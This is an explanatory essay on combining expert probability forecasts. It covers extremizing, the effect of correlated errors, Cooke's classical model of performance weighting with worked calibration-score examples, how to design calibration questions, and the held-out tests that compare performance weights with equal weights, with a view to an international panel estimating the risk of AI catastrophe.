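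Extremizing, which means pushing a combined probability away from 50%, has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, according to studies cited by Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) in *Every pooling rule has its world*. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a theoretical reason: when forecasters hold different information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. This assumes that each forecaster uses their own information well. Tammet and colleagues show that if two experts have separate evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies, the plain geometric mean of odds is exactly right and any extremizing would overshoot.

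A worse difficulty for rare events is that 50% may be the wrong point to push estimates away from. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and their combined estimate should be 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%. Standard extremizing would lower the estimate in both cases. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) proposes a method that accounts for the starting point. It works well when everyone agrees on that point, as they might about how often it rains in Phoenix.

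For the panel of 0.1%, 1% and 30%, extremizing the combined estimate of 1.6% with γ = 2 gives about 0.03%. But if all three experts had started from 0.1% and then found entirely separate evidence, the correct combined probability would be 81%. Experts on AI catastrophe have no agreed starting point, and most of them read the same reports, so it would be rash for an international body to extremize their answers.

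### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Averaging works because errors cancel. One expert guesses too high, another too low, and the average lands closer to the truth than most of them. Write V for the variance of an expert's error, which is its average squared size if the errors centre on zero. If the errors are independent, the average of n experts has variance V/n. (For rare events, it is better to think of errors on the log-odds scale, where being wrong by a factor of ten counts about the same at 0.1% as at 1%.)

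Giving better experts more weight helps further if analysts know who they are. If two experts make independent errors, one with variance V and the other with 2V, equal weights give a combined variance of 0.75V. The best weights, two-thirds for the better expert and one-third for the other, lower it to 0.67V, but swapping them by mistake raises it to 1.00V. Because the mistake adds 0.25V and the right choice removes only 0.08V, analysts have to identify the better expert three times in four to do as well on average as with equal weights.

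Suppose the analysts use calibration questions to decide which expert deserves more weight, comparing the experts' average squared errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the analysts pick the wrong expert about 26% of the time with four questions, and weighting does slightly more harm than good. With ten questions, they pick the wrong expert about 14% of the time, and weighting reduces the variance by around 5% compared with equal weights. That is a small gain for the work of writing ten good questions and persuading experts to sit a test. When the gap in skill is bigger, weighting helps with fewer questions.

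A simple average of forecasts often matches or beats combinations whose weights should be better in theory, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights from short records, and errors in the estimates offset the gain. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed elicitation methods for the OECD's work on AI capabilities, add that valid performance weights are hard to obtain and that the process may alienate the experts. These problems don't show that performance weighting fails, and researchers have compared it with equal weighting on many real panels.

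### When experts share their errors

The formula V/n understates the variance of the average because it assumes that the experts' errors are independent. AI experts go to the same conferences, read the same papers and often work for the same few employers. If they have all overlooked the same thing, adding more of them to the average won't correct the error.

Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the average is then the sum of n terms equal to V and n(n − 1) terms equal to rV, all divided by n², which simplifies to

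V[(1 − r)/n + r]

The first part shrinks as the panel grows, but the second part doesn't. With 40 experts, the size of the UN panel, and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.3175V, about what three independent experts would give. Doubling the panel to 80 hardly changes this, and an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent experts. Nobody knows r for judgments of AI risk, since measuring it would require knowing the errors, but 0.3 doesn't seem high for people who rely on such similar sources.

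Shared error also doesn't show up in the panel's own answers. If all 40 experts are too low by the same amount, they agree with one another and the panel looks confident. A margin of error calculated from the spread of the answers reflects only the first part of the formula. With n = 40 and r = 0.3, the true uncertainty is more than four times that margin.

The way to improve such a panel is to lower r by recruiting people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose errors correlate at 0.5 between experts with the same background and at 0.1 between experts with different ones. Forty experts from one background are then worth about two independent experts, while forty drawn equally from five backgrounds are worth about five.

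Variety can even make up for lower individual accuracy. If 40 experts' errors correlate at 0.3, as before, adding a 41st expert of the same kind reduces the variance of the average by about 0.1%. Adding a newcomer whose errors are independent of the others' but have twice the variance reduces it by more than 4%, even with an equal 1/41 share of the weight. The ideal weight for this newcomer, the least accurate person on the panel, would be nearly 14%. Analysts who score each expert separately and weight by the scores will miss this benefit, because it comes from how the newcomer's errors relate to everyone else's.

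A body that recruits widely for fairness may also get a more accurate estimate, depending on whether the differences it recruits for lead to different errors. Differences in region might, especially on questions about how people will use or misuse AI locally, but differences in training and employer could easily matter more. A researcher in Nairobi and one in Buenos Aires who learned about AI risk from the same few English-language reports may make more similar mistakes than an engineer and an insurance underwriter who both live in London. Saeri and colleagues looked for variety in region, training, employer and type of expertise, though most of their experts still came from Europe and North America.

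## How does weighting by calibration questions work?

Roger Cooke's classical model sets the weights in a linear pool using the experts' answers to calibration questions. Each expert receives one score for calibration and one for informativeness, and the two scores determine how much that expert's distributions count in the pool.

### Scoring calibration

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, in that order.

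Analysts count the true answers in each bin and divide by the number of questions, N, to get the observed shares s. They compare these with the expected shares p by calculating the relative information

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

where Σ means adding up the four bins, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing. I is zero when the observed and expected shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The same mismatch is stronger evidence against an expert when it comes from more questions, so analysts multiply I by 2N.

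If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's 2N·I, which is about how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the bin counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is I = 0.044, so 2N·I is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer bin. A second expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have. For this expert, 2N·I is 15.0 and the score is about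 0.002.

Other patterns on ten questions give scores in between:

| Bin counts | Expert's fault | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges too wide | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Ranges somewhat too narrow | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | Medians nearly always too low | 7.6 | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Ranges much too narrow | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The fourth expert shows why analysts use four bins. Nine of the ten true answers fell inside the expert's 90% ranges, which looks perfect, but nine of the ten were also above the expert's medians, when only about five should have been.

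Two well-calibrated experts can get quite different scores. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions except for four medians. One expert got those four medians exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so this expert's counts became 1, 6, 2 and 1 and the score fell to 0.39, while the other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that analysts shouldn't read much into differences between good scores, especially as the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with only ten questions. That is sensible advice, but the classical model sets weights in proportion to the scores, so the second expert would get about twice the weight of the first.

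The score also doesn't depend on how far the median was from the truth. Cooke left distance out because calibration questions come in different units, and there is no obvious way to add an error in bacteria counts to an error in micrograms per litre.

### Scoring informativeness

To score informativeness, analysts first fix a range for each question. It covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, if known, plus an extra 10% on each side. They then compare the expert's distribution with a flat one that spreads probability evenly over this range. The formula is the same as before, with different inputs:

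informativeness = Σ p ln(p/r)

Here p is again 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and r is the share of the range that each of the expert's bins covers. Analysts average the result over the questions.

Suppose the question asks for a percentage and the range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Each further halving of the interval adds roughly 0.6. A wide interval can also be informative. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 does as well as the one who answers 40, 50 and 60. The interval is three times as wide, but it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

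Because the range depends on everyone's answers, one expert's wild guess can stretch it and make all the others look more informative.

### From scores to weights

Analysts multiply the two scores, set the product to zero for anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to one. Three of the experts in the table above might have these informativeness scores:

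| Bin counts | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 84% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The third expert is three times as informative as the first but has almost no influence. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Aspinall and colleagues explain that Cooke designed the product of the two scores this way so that confidence couldn't make up for poor calibration.

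Analysts choose the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn, rather than using the 5% level common in significance tests. The lowest score keeps everyone in, the next lowest drops one person, and the highest leaves only the best-calibrated expert, or several if they tie. For each cut-off, analysts build the pool, read off its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every calibration question, and score it as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information scores. Cooke calls a pooled distribution a "decision maker", although it isn't a person.

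A pool can score better than any of its members, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score, so no cut-off could separate them. The pool of all three did worse than any of them did alone. Removing one expert, whose medians correlated with another's, solved the problem.

So far each expert has had one weight for all questions, which Cooke calls a global weight. Item weights instead use the expert's informativeness on each question, but keep the same calibration score. An economist who gives narrow ranges for employment and a wide one for energy use has less influence on the energy question. This lets experts signal where they know less, but someone who is wrongly confident about a question gains influence on it. Hanea and Nane compared the two methods on the calibration questions of 74 studies.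 Item weights gave a more informative pool in 57% of the studies, but a better-calibrated one in only 21%.

### Why honest answers pay

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they really believe. Cooke showed that the classical model's weights have this property in the long run, provided the cut-off is above zero.

An expert who wants to look precise could report ranges half as wide as the ones they believe. This adds about 0.6 to the informativeness score, but more true answers fall outside the ranges. As the number of questions grows, 2N·I grows and the calibration score approaches zero, so the product of the two scores does too. An expert who reports very wide ranges to be safe gets a lower informativeness score immediately and, with enough questions, a lower calibration score as well. For example, the pattern 0, 5, 5, 0 has a calibration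 score of 0.55 on ten questions, but the same proportions on fifty questions score about 0.015.

The condition "in the long run" matters because real tests are short. Ten questions are enough to penalize severe overconfidence, but they hardly penalize excessive caution.

The scoring rule also applies only to the calibration questions. In *Building on Foundations*, an interview by Nane and Hanea (2021), Cooke says that gaming the system is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that he and his colleagues suspected only one expert in all their applications of letting business interests affect the answers. It is hard to see how analysts would spot an expert who answers the calibration questions honestly, earns a high weight and then slants the answers to the target questions. If nobody can check those answers, the incentive to be honest has to come from elsewhere, such as rules on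 conflicts of interest.

### Why one or two experts get nearly all the weight

The calibration score falls almost exponentially as the mismatch grows, so moderate differences in performance become enormous differences in weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. In 12 of them, the pool with item weights was identical to the single best expert's assessment.

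Longer tests make this more extreme. On ten questions, the first expert in the table scores about 460 times as high as the expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. If both keep the same proportions on twenty questions, the ratio is more than 400,000. The difference between the experts is the same, but the longer test gives stronger evidence of it, and the classical model weights experts by the strength of that evidence. Weights chosen to minimise the error of the average would be much more even. An expert whose errors had half the variance of another's would get only twice the weight.

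Cooke doesn't claim that his weights follow from a theory of optimal averaging. In the interview, he compares combining experts to designing a bicycle, which has to obey the laws of physics but whose design nobody can derive from them. On this view, the weights should be judged by how well they predict, which the next section covers.

The cut-off concentrates the weights further. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts. With the optimised cut-off, the weights were as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.4 experts had shared them equally. Without a cut-off, the equivalent number was 2.8 to 4.4, and the pool predicted new questions better.

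The expert who gets most of the weight may not be well calibrated. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every calibration question had calibration scores below 0.001. The best of them still received 98.2% of the weight, because the procedure set the cut-off at 0.000023. Poor scores are common. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count only 133 of 516 experts with calibration scores above 0.05, although most panels had at least one such expert. Excalibur, the usual software, has a setting called calibration power that lowers the number of questions in the formula and so evens out the scores. Hanea and Nane advise against using it to rescue a panel with poor scores, and suggest that equal weights would be much better.

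Which expert scores highest can also depend on the choice of questions. In the ten-question example, moving one true answer from the second bin to the first changes the counts from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 2, 3, 4, 1 and lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke says in the interview that removing a single question typically changes a score by a factor of two or three. For a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, he and his colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

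This is awkward for an international body, which may recruit 40 experts from across every region and then publish an estimate that comes almost entirely from one of them, chosen by a narrow margin. The other experts still affect the ranges that determine informativeness, and their answers show how much the result would change if the top expert dropped out. In an earlier ice-sheet study, the pool gave weight to only two experts, but removing a third whose weight was zero cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Still, few governments would accept that an expert with zero weight had been fully heard.

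Cooke proposes that experts agree to the method before anyone knows the result. They don't have to adopt the pooled estimate as their own opinion, but anyone who later rejects it has to explain which principle the method broke or how to improve it. He calls this "rational consensus". Members of the UN panel, by contrast, accept or reject the conclusions directly.

### What makes a good calibration question

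Everything so far assumes that an expert who does well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions. How plausible that is depends on which calibration questions the analysts choose.

Calibration questions should come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which Cooke compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness. On general-knowledge questions the two groups did about equally well, and those scores didn't predict performance in the field. This is why Colson and Cooke rule out questions like "What is the population of Venice?" However, teachers and students are easy to tell apart, so the experiment is weaker evidence that calibration questions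 can rank experienced specialists, who make up most real panels.

Calibration questions should be ones the experts can reason about, since they don't know the answers. A question that tests only memory shows who has read a particular report but gives little evidence of how someone handles uncertainty.

Predictions make better calibration questions than questions about the past, because nobody can look up or remember the answer. Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the World Health Organization is due to publish its figures for recent years in December, analysts can ask the panel to predict them and score the answers a few weeks later. Such questions also resemble the target questions, whereas experts can often tell that a question about the past is a test.

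Suitable reports don't always appear at the right moment, so analysts often use past data that the experts are unlikely to have seen, such as confidential records. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator asked about past changes in food prices in order to weight forecasts of future ones. Other analysts ask about a neighbouring subject. Biologists had no data on how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently reached, so their calibration questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane rank questions about past data from a neighbouring subject as the last resort.

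Calibration questions should also match the target questions in format, because skill at one kind of probability judgment may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, whatever the number of target questions. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 when there are up to 35 target questions and at least a day to answer them, though they note that these numbers come from experience rather than from studies of how experts behave or tire.

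Extra questions help less if they are related. The calibration score assumes the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If a global shock raises all the true values, even a perfectly calibrated expert can score poorly. In Calleo's simulations with 20 questions, up to 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when about 5% should have. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Ten questions about AI benchmarks would have the same weakness, since one strong new model could raise all ten scores.

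Writing good calibration questions takes specialist knowledge. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting one or two experts in the field, who then can't serve on the panel, a real drawback where experts are scarce. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) describes the difficulty in clinical trials, where the questions have to be close enough to the trial to be a fair test without overlapping with what the experts are there to estimate.

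When relevant questions are hard to find, analysts can settle for equal weights or use easier, less relevant questions. *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (Hemming, Hanea and Burgman, 2021) examines this choice. Cooke has a standard reply to people who doubt that calibration questions represent the target questions. He asks them to imagine two experts, one accurate and informative on the calibration questions and the other wildly overconfident. If they would trust both equally on the target questions, he says, the calibration questions have failed. This is a useful check on the questions before the elicitation begins. But people may trust the first expert more out of a general respect for test results, so their answer can't show that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions.

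### Yes-or-no events

The bins don't work for questions such as whether an event will happen by 2030, because the expert gives one probability and no percentiles. Cooke proposed a version of the classical model for such events, but few analysts have used it, and Excalibur doesn't include it. Forecasting tournaments mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An expert who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

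The Brier score is strictly proper even on a single question, meaning that experts get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. An expert who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100% would give an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% would give 0.25.

Analysts need many more yes-or-no questions than percentile questions, because each outcome reveals less. To check whether events that an expert rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, they need a good number of events rated near 30%, and more at every other level. Calibration is hardest to check for rare events. Suppose ten independent events each have a 10% chance, and one expert says 10% every time while another says 1%. There is a 35% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the expert who said 1% gets the better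 score despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

Language models can answer hundreds of questions, which human experts are unwilling to do. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering multiple-choice questions. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% with five calibration questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

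Cooke sees promise in the IDEA protocol for human experts, who estimate privately, see one another's answers and then estimate again. Their estimates can then be weighted by calibration scores. He regards selecting superforecasters by their Brier scores as another form of performance weighting, because everyone else gets a weight of zero, but he thinks it takes too much time and too many people for most scientific questions.

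Hanea and Nane also warn against mixing the two formats in one study, so good scores on percentile questions are a doubtful basis for weighting experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe. To set those weights, a body would have to test the probabilities the experts give for other events, and ten events wouldn't be enough.

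## Does weighting by performance give better estimates than equal weights?

Performance weighting usually does modestly better than equal weighting on test questions that were not used to set the weights. Its advantage comes from narrower ranges, not from better calibration. Most of the evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who publish the data from the studies that clients commission.

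### The studies since 2006

Studies before 2006 varied widely in design; one had 5 calibration questions and another had 55. Colson and Cooke therefore focused on 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. The subjects ranged from air traffic controllers' errors to the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions.

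Of the 320 experts in these studies, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual level for rejecting the hypothesis that someone is well calibrated, and half scored below 0.005. But in 26 of the 33 panels, the best expert scored above 0.05.

Colson and Cooke compared performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the combined score, which is calibration multiplied by informativeness. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies. When quantile averaging was included, performance weighting scored highest in 26 studies, quantile averaging in 4 and equal weighting in 3. These tallies are inconsistent, because equal weighting must have beaten performance weighting in all 3 studies where it came first, but it did so in only 1 study in the two-way comparison. The analysts may have used different versions of the weights. The advantage also looks large. Compared with the equal-weighted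 pool, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high and the best single expert 1.8 times as high.

These comparisons make performance weighting look better than it is, because the analysts chose the weights and the cut-off to get the highest score on the same questions. If ten experts were all perfectly calibrated, their calibration scores would differ only by luck. Each score would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and would average 0.5, but the best of the ten would average about 0.91. An analyst who gave all the weight to the best-scoring expert would report about 0.91 on average, but could expect only 0.5 on the next set of questions. Real experts differ in skill, so weighting them by performance achieves more than this, but part of the 3.4 is luck of the same kind.

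### Tests on questions held back

A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the pools on the rest. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the classical model this way. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur about one time in five.

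Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing questions one at a time to test performance weighting handicaps it. When analysts remove a question that one expert got badly wrong, that expert's weight rises just before the pool is tested on it. Cooke later illustrated the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, their records are equally good and the pool gives heads 50%. If analysts then remove one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, so the pool gives heads 68% and the removed tail only 32%. Removing a head likewise leaves the pool giving that head only 32%. Over ten tosses, the pool looks about a hundred times worse than if it had stayed at 50%.

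The bias is real, but it arises because a single question can change the weights so much, and that sensitivity is also a weakness of the weights.

Cooke's own test used 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each. He set the weights on half of each study's questions, scored the pools on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of that happening by chance at 0.12%. This calculation treats the two halves of a study as independent, although the same experts answered both. Performance weighting won both halves in 9 studies, lost both in 2 and split the other 2. If the 2 split studies are excluded, the probability of winning at least 9 of the remaining 11 by luck is about 3%, which is still fairly strong evidence. A few of the wins mean little. In one study both pools were very badly calibrated, and performance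 weighting won with combined scores of 0.00041 against 0.00036 on one half and 0.000156 against 0.000154 on the other.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible way of dividing the questions, which for a study with ten questions means 1,022 divisions. Performance weighting did better on average than equal weighting in 45 of their 62 studies. They had split the largest studies into parts to save computing time, so some of the 62 shared the same experts. When Colson and Cooke removed those, and the studies that were also in their own collection, performance weighting did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

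Colson and Cooke then ran a corrected version of the same code on their 33 studies. The weights are erratic if they are based on few questions, but the test is weak if few questions are left for it. They used 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% for the test, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies, and its combined score was typically 1.44 times as high, much less than the 3.4 times on the questions that set the weights. When they used only 20% to 40% of the questions to set the weights, it won in 19 or 20 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

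*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

| Test | Questions held back | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
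| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33 above them and the three older tests used many of the same panels. Even so, a difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

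### Where the advantage comes from

On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, the equal-weighted pools were slightly better calibrated than the performance-weighted pools, with average calibration scores of 0.54 and 0.43. Performance weighting still did better overall because its pools were much more informative. In the 33 earlier studies, they were about twice as informative when at least half of the questions were used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues explain that doubling the informativeness score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

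Whether this makes the estimates better depends on their use. A ministry choosing between two job training schemes may gain a lot from a range half as wide and lose little from a small drop in calibration. An agency setting the height of a sea wall has more to lose if the truth falls outside the range. The combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, so doubling informativeness makes up for halving calibration, and not everyone would accept that trade-off.

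The held-back questions are also a weak test of how well the pools describe extreme outcomes. In a study with ten calibration questions, the test uses only two at a time. If one of the two true answers lies outside the pool's 90% interval, the pool can still score about 0.19, far above the threshold for failure.

The advantage of performance weighting varies a lot between studies, mostly with the quality of the best expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting. Otherwise it scored only 1.2 times as high. The number of experts, the number of calibration questions and the choice between individual and group interviews mattered less. A panel with no well-calibrated experts therefore can't gain much from performance weighting.

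Performance weighting sometimes does worse than equal weighting. In a study where eight experts made estimates about surgical procedures, performance weighting had the better combined score on the questions that set the weights, 0.61 against 0.36. On held-back questions it scored worse than equal weighting however many questions analysts used to set the weights, and when they used 80% of the questions, its score was less than half that of equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest running the held-back test routinely in each study, and considering equal weights if performance weighting wins only on the questions that set the weights. This seems a sensible safeguard, and it requires no extra work from the experts because they have already answered the questions.

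### Are the central estimates closer to the truth?

Officials often ask for a single number, usually the median. The classical model doesn't reward experts for medians close to the true answer, so performance weighting needn't make the combined median more accurate. Cooke and colleagues tested whether it does on 570 of the calibration questions from the 49 studies. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians with equal weights, typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times the error of the equal-weighted linear pool's median.

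The reported improvements of 65% and 46% are reductions in error of about 39% and 32%. The equal-weighted pool's error was only about 1.13 times that of the performance-weighted pool (1.65 / 1.46). Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions before taking the median, which analysts can do without any calibration questions.

For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true answer was 200. Very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

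The extra gain from the weights is also uncertain. In their 2019 working paper, Cooke and colleagues reported improvements over the same benchmark of 58% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights, which would make the equal-weighted pool's error about 1.22 times as large. In the published version, the performance-weighted median was within 10% of the truth on 94 of 569 questions, and the equal-weighted median on 81. Both versions tested the weights on the questions used to set them, which favors performance weighting, though probably less so here because the weights don't directly reward accurate medians.

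Eggstaff and colleagues used held-back questions and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same questions millions of times in different combinations, so the large count overstates the strength of the evidence. An older experiment that Cooke mentions in his reply to Clemen found no significant difference between the two methods' medians. Together, the results suggest that performance weighting improves central estimates somewhat, but less than it narrows the ranges.

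### Is the skill real, and does it last?

*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015) started a dispute in the journal *Risk Analysis* about whether unequal weights are worth the effort. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) describes the main objections. Opponents of performance weighting argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Bolger and Rowe also want evidence that the weights improve predictions on the target questions, not just on other calibration questions, and they recommend that experts reach a joint judgment through discussion instead.

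Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke tested the claim that differences in experts' scores are only noise. Suppose 15 experts have each answered ten questions. The researchers build an artificial expert by picking one of the 15 answers to each question at random. They build the next from the remaining answers, and continue until they have a scrambled panel of 15. They repeat this process 1,000 times. Scrambling doesn't affect the equal-weighted pool, since all the answers are still there. But if some experts are consistently better than others, scrambling mixes their good answers with other people's bad ones, so the real panel should look different from the scrambled ones.

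Weighting by performance usually gives better estimates than equal weights. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the scrambled panels, and in 20 it was in the top 5%, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The worst experts in real panels also did much worse than the worst experts in scrambled panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies. Bolger and Rowe's objection therefore holds for some panels, but analysts can usually detect real differences between experts.

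However, Cooke and colleagues go too far when they treat this as a refutation of equal weighting. They argue that equal weights can match performance weights only if experts don't really differ, but experts can differ in skill and still be too hard to rank from a short test. In the earlier example, one expert's errors had twice the variance of the other's, yet four calibration questions were too few to make performance weighting worthwhile.

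The scrambling test can't show how long differences in performance last. An expert who was tired during the session, or who misunderstood what a 5th percentile is, would do badly on all ten questions, and the test would count this as a real difference. Experts usually answer the target questions in the same session, so the same problem could affect those answers too, in which case it makes sense to give that expert less weight. It would make much less sense to reuse the weights for a new panel a year later.

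The objection about target questions is harder to answer. Every test that holds back calibration questions measures how well experts' performance on some questions with known answers predicts their performance on others, but the target questions are often further into the future or about rarer events. The target quantities later became known in a few studies, but usually this doesn't happen in time to be useful. Hanea and colleagues share Bolger and Rowe's concern, but argue that a test on held-back questions is still better than no test. That is fair, but such a test supports performance weighting only as far as the calibration questions resemble the target questions.

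Robert Winkler, a specialist in combining forecasts who joined the 2015 exchange, thought that informativeness usually matters more than calibration. The classical model puts calibration first, and Hanea and colleagues defend that priority. Yet Winkler's view makes the test results look better for performance weighting, because it beat equal weights on held-back questions only in informativeness. Someone who cares mainly about calibration would slightly prefer equal weights.

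Winkler had also proposed, decades earlier, that analysts score each answer separately with a strictly proper rule and add up the scores. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke gives an example against this. Two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts of rain for the next day, giving each of the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but scores better on a quadratic rule closely related to the Brier score (0.835 against 0.665, where higher is better).

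Cooke sees this as a defect of the rule. Yet the second forecaster is far more useful to anyone who has seen enough of the record, because it rains whenever that forecaster puts the chance above 50%. Calibration matters most when people have to take a probability at face value, as a government does when it hears one estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and will never see a thousand similar forecasts by the same expert.

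### Status, discussion and the IDEA protocol

Some analysts would like to give better experts more weight without testing them, but the obvious substitutes for a test don't work well. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops with life scientists, an expert's standing among colleagues was a poor guide to accuracy. In a few other studies, experts' ratings of one another correlated negatively with performance. Weights based on how often other researchers cite an expert have done about as well as equal weights. Burgman and colleagues recommend a broadly defined group of experts, structured questions and feedback.

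The IDEA protocol puts that advice into practice. It has four steps, which give it its name:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers it privately.
- **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and, with a facilitator, compare evidence and clear up differences over what the question means.
- **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second answer, which the others can't connect to a name.
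- **Aggregate.** The analysts combine the second answers with a formula, using equal or unequal weights.

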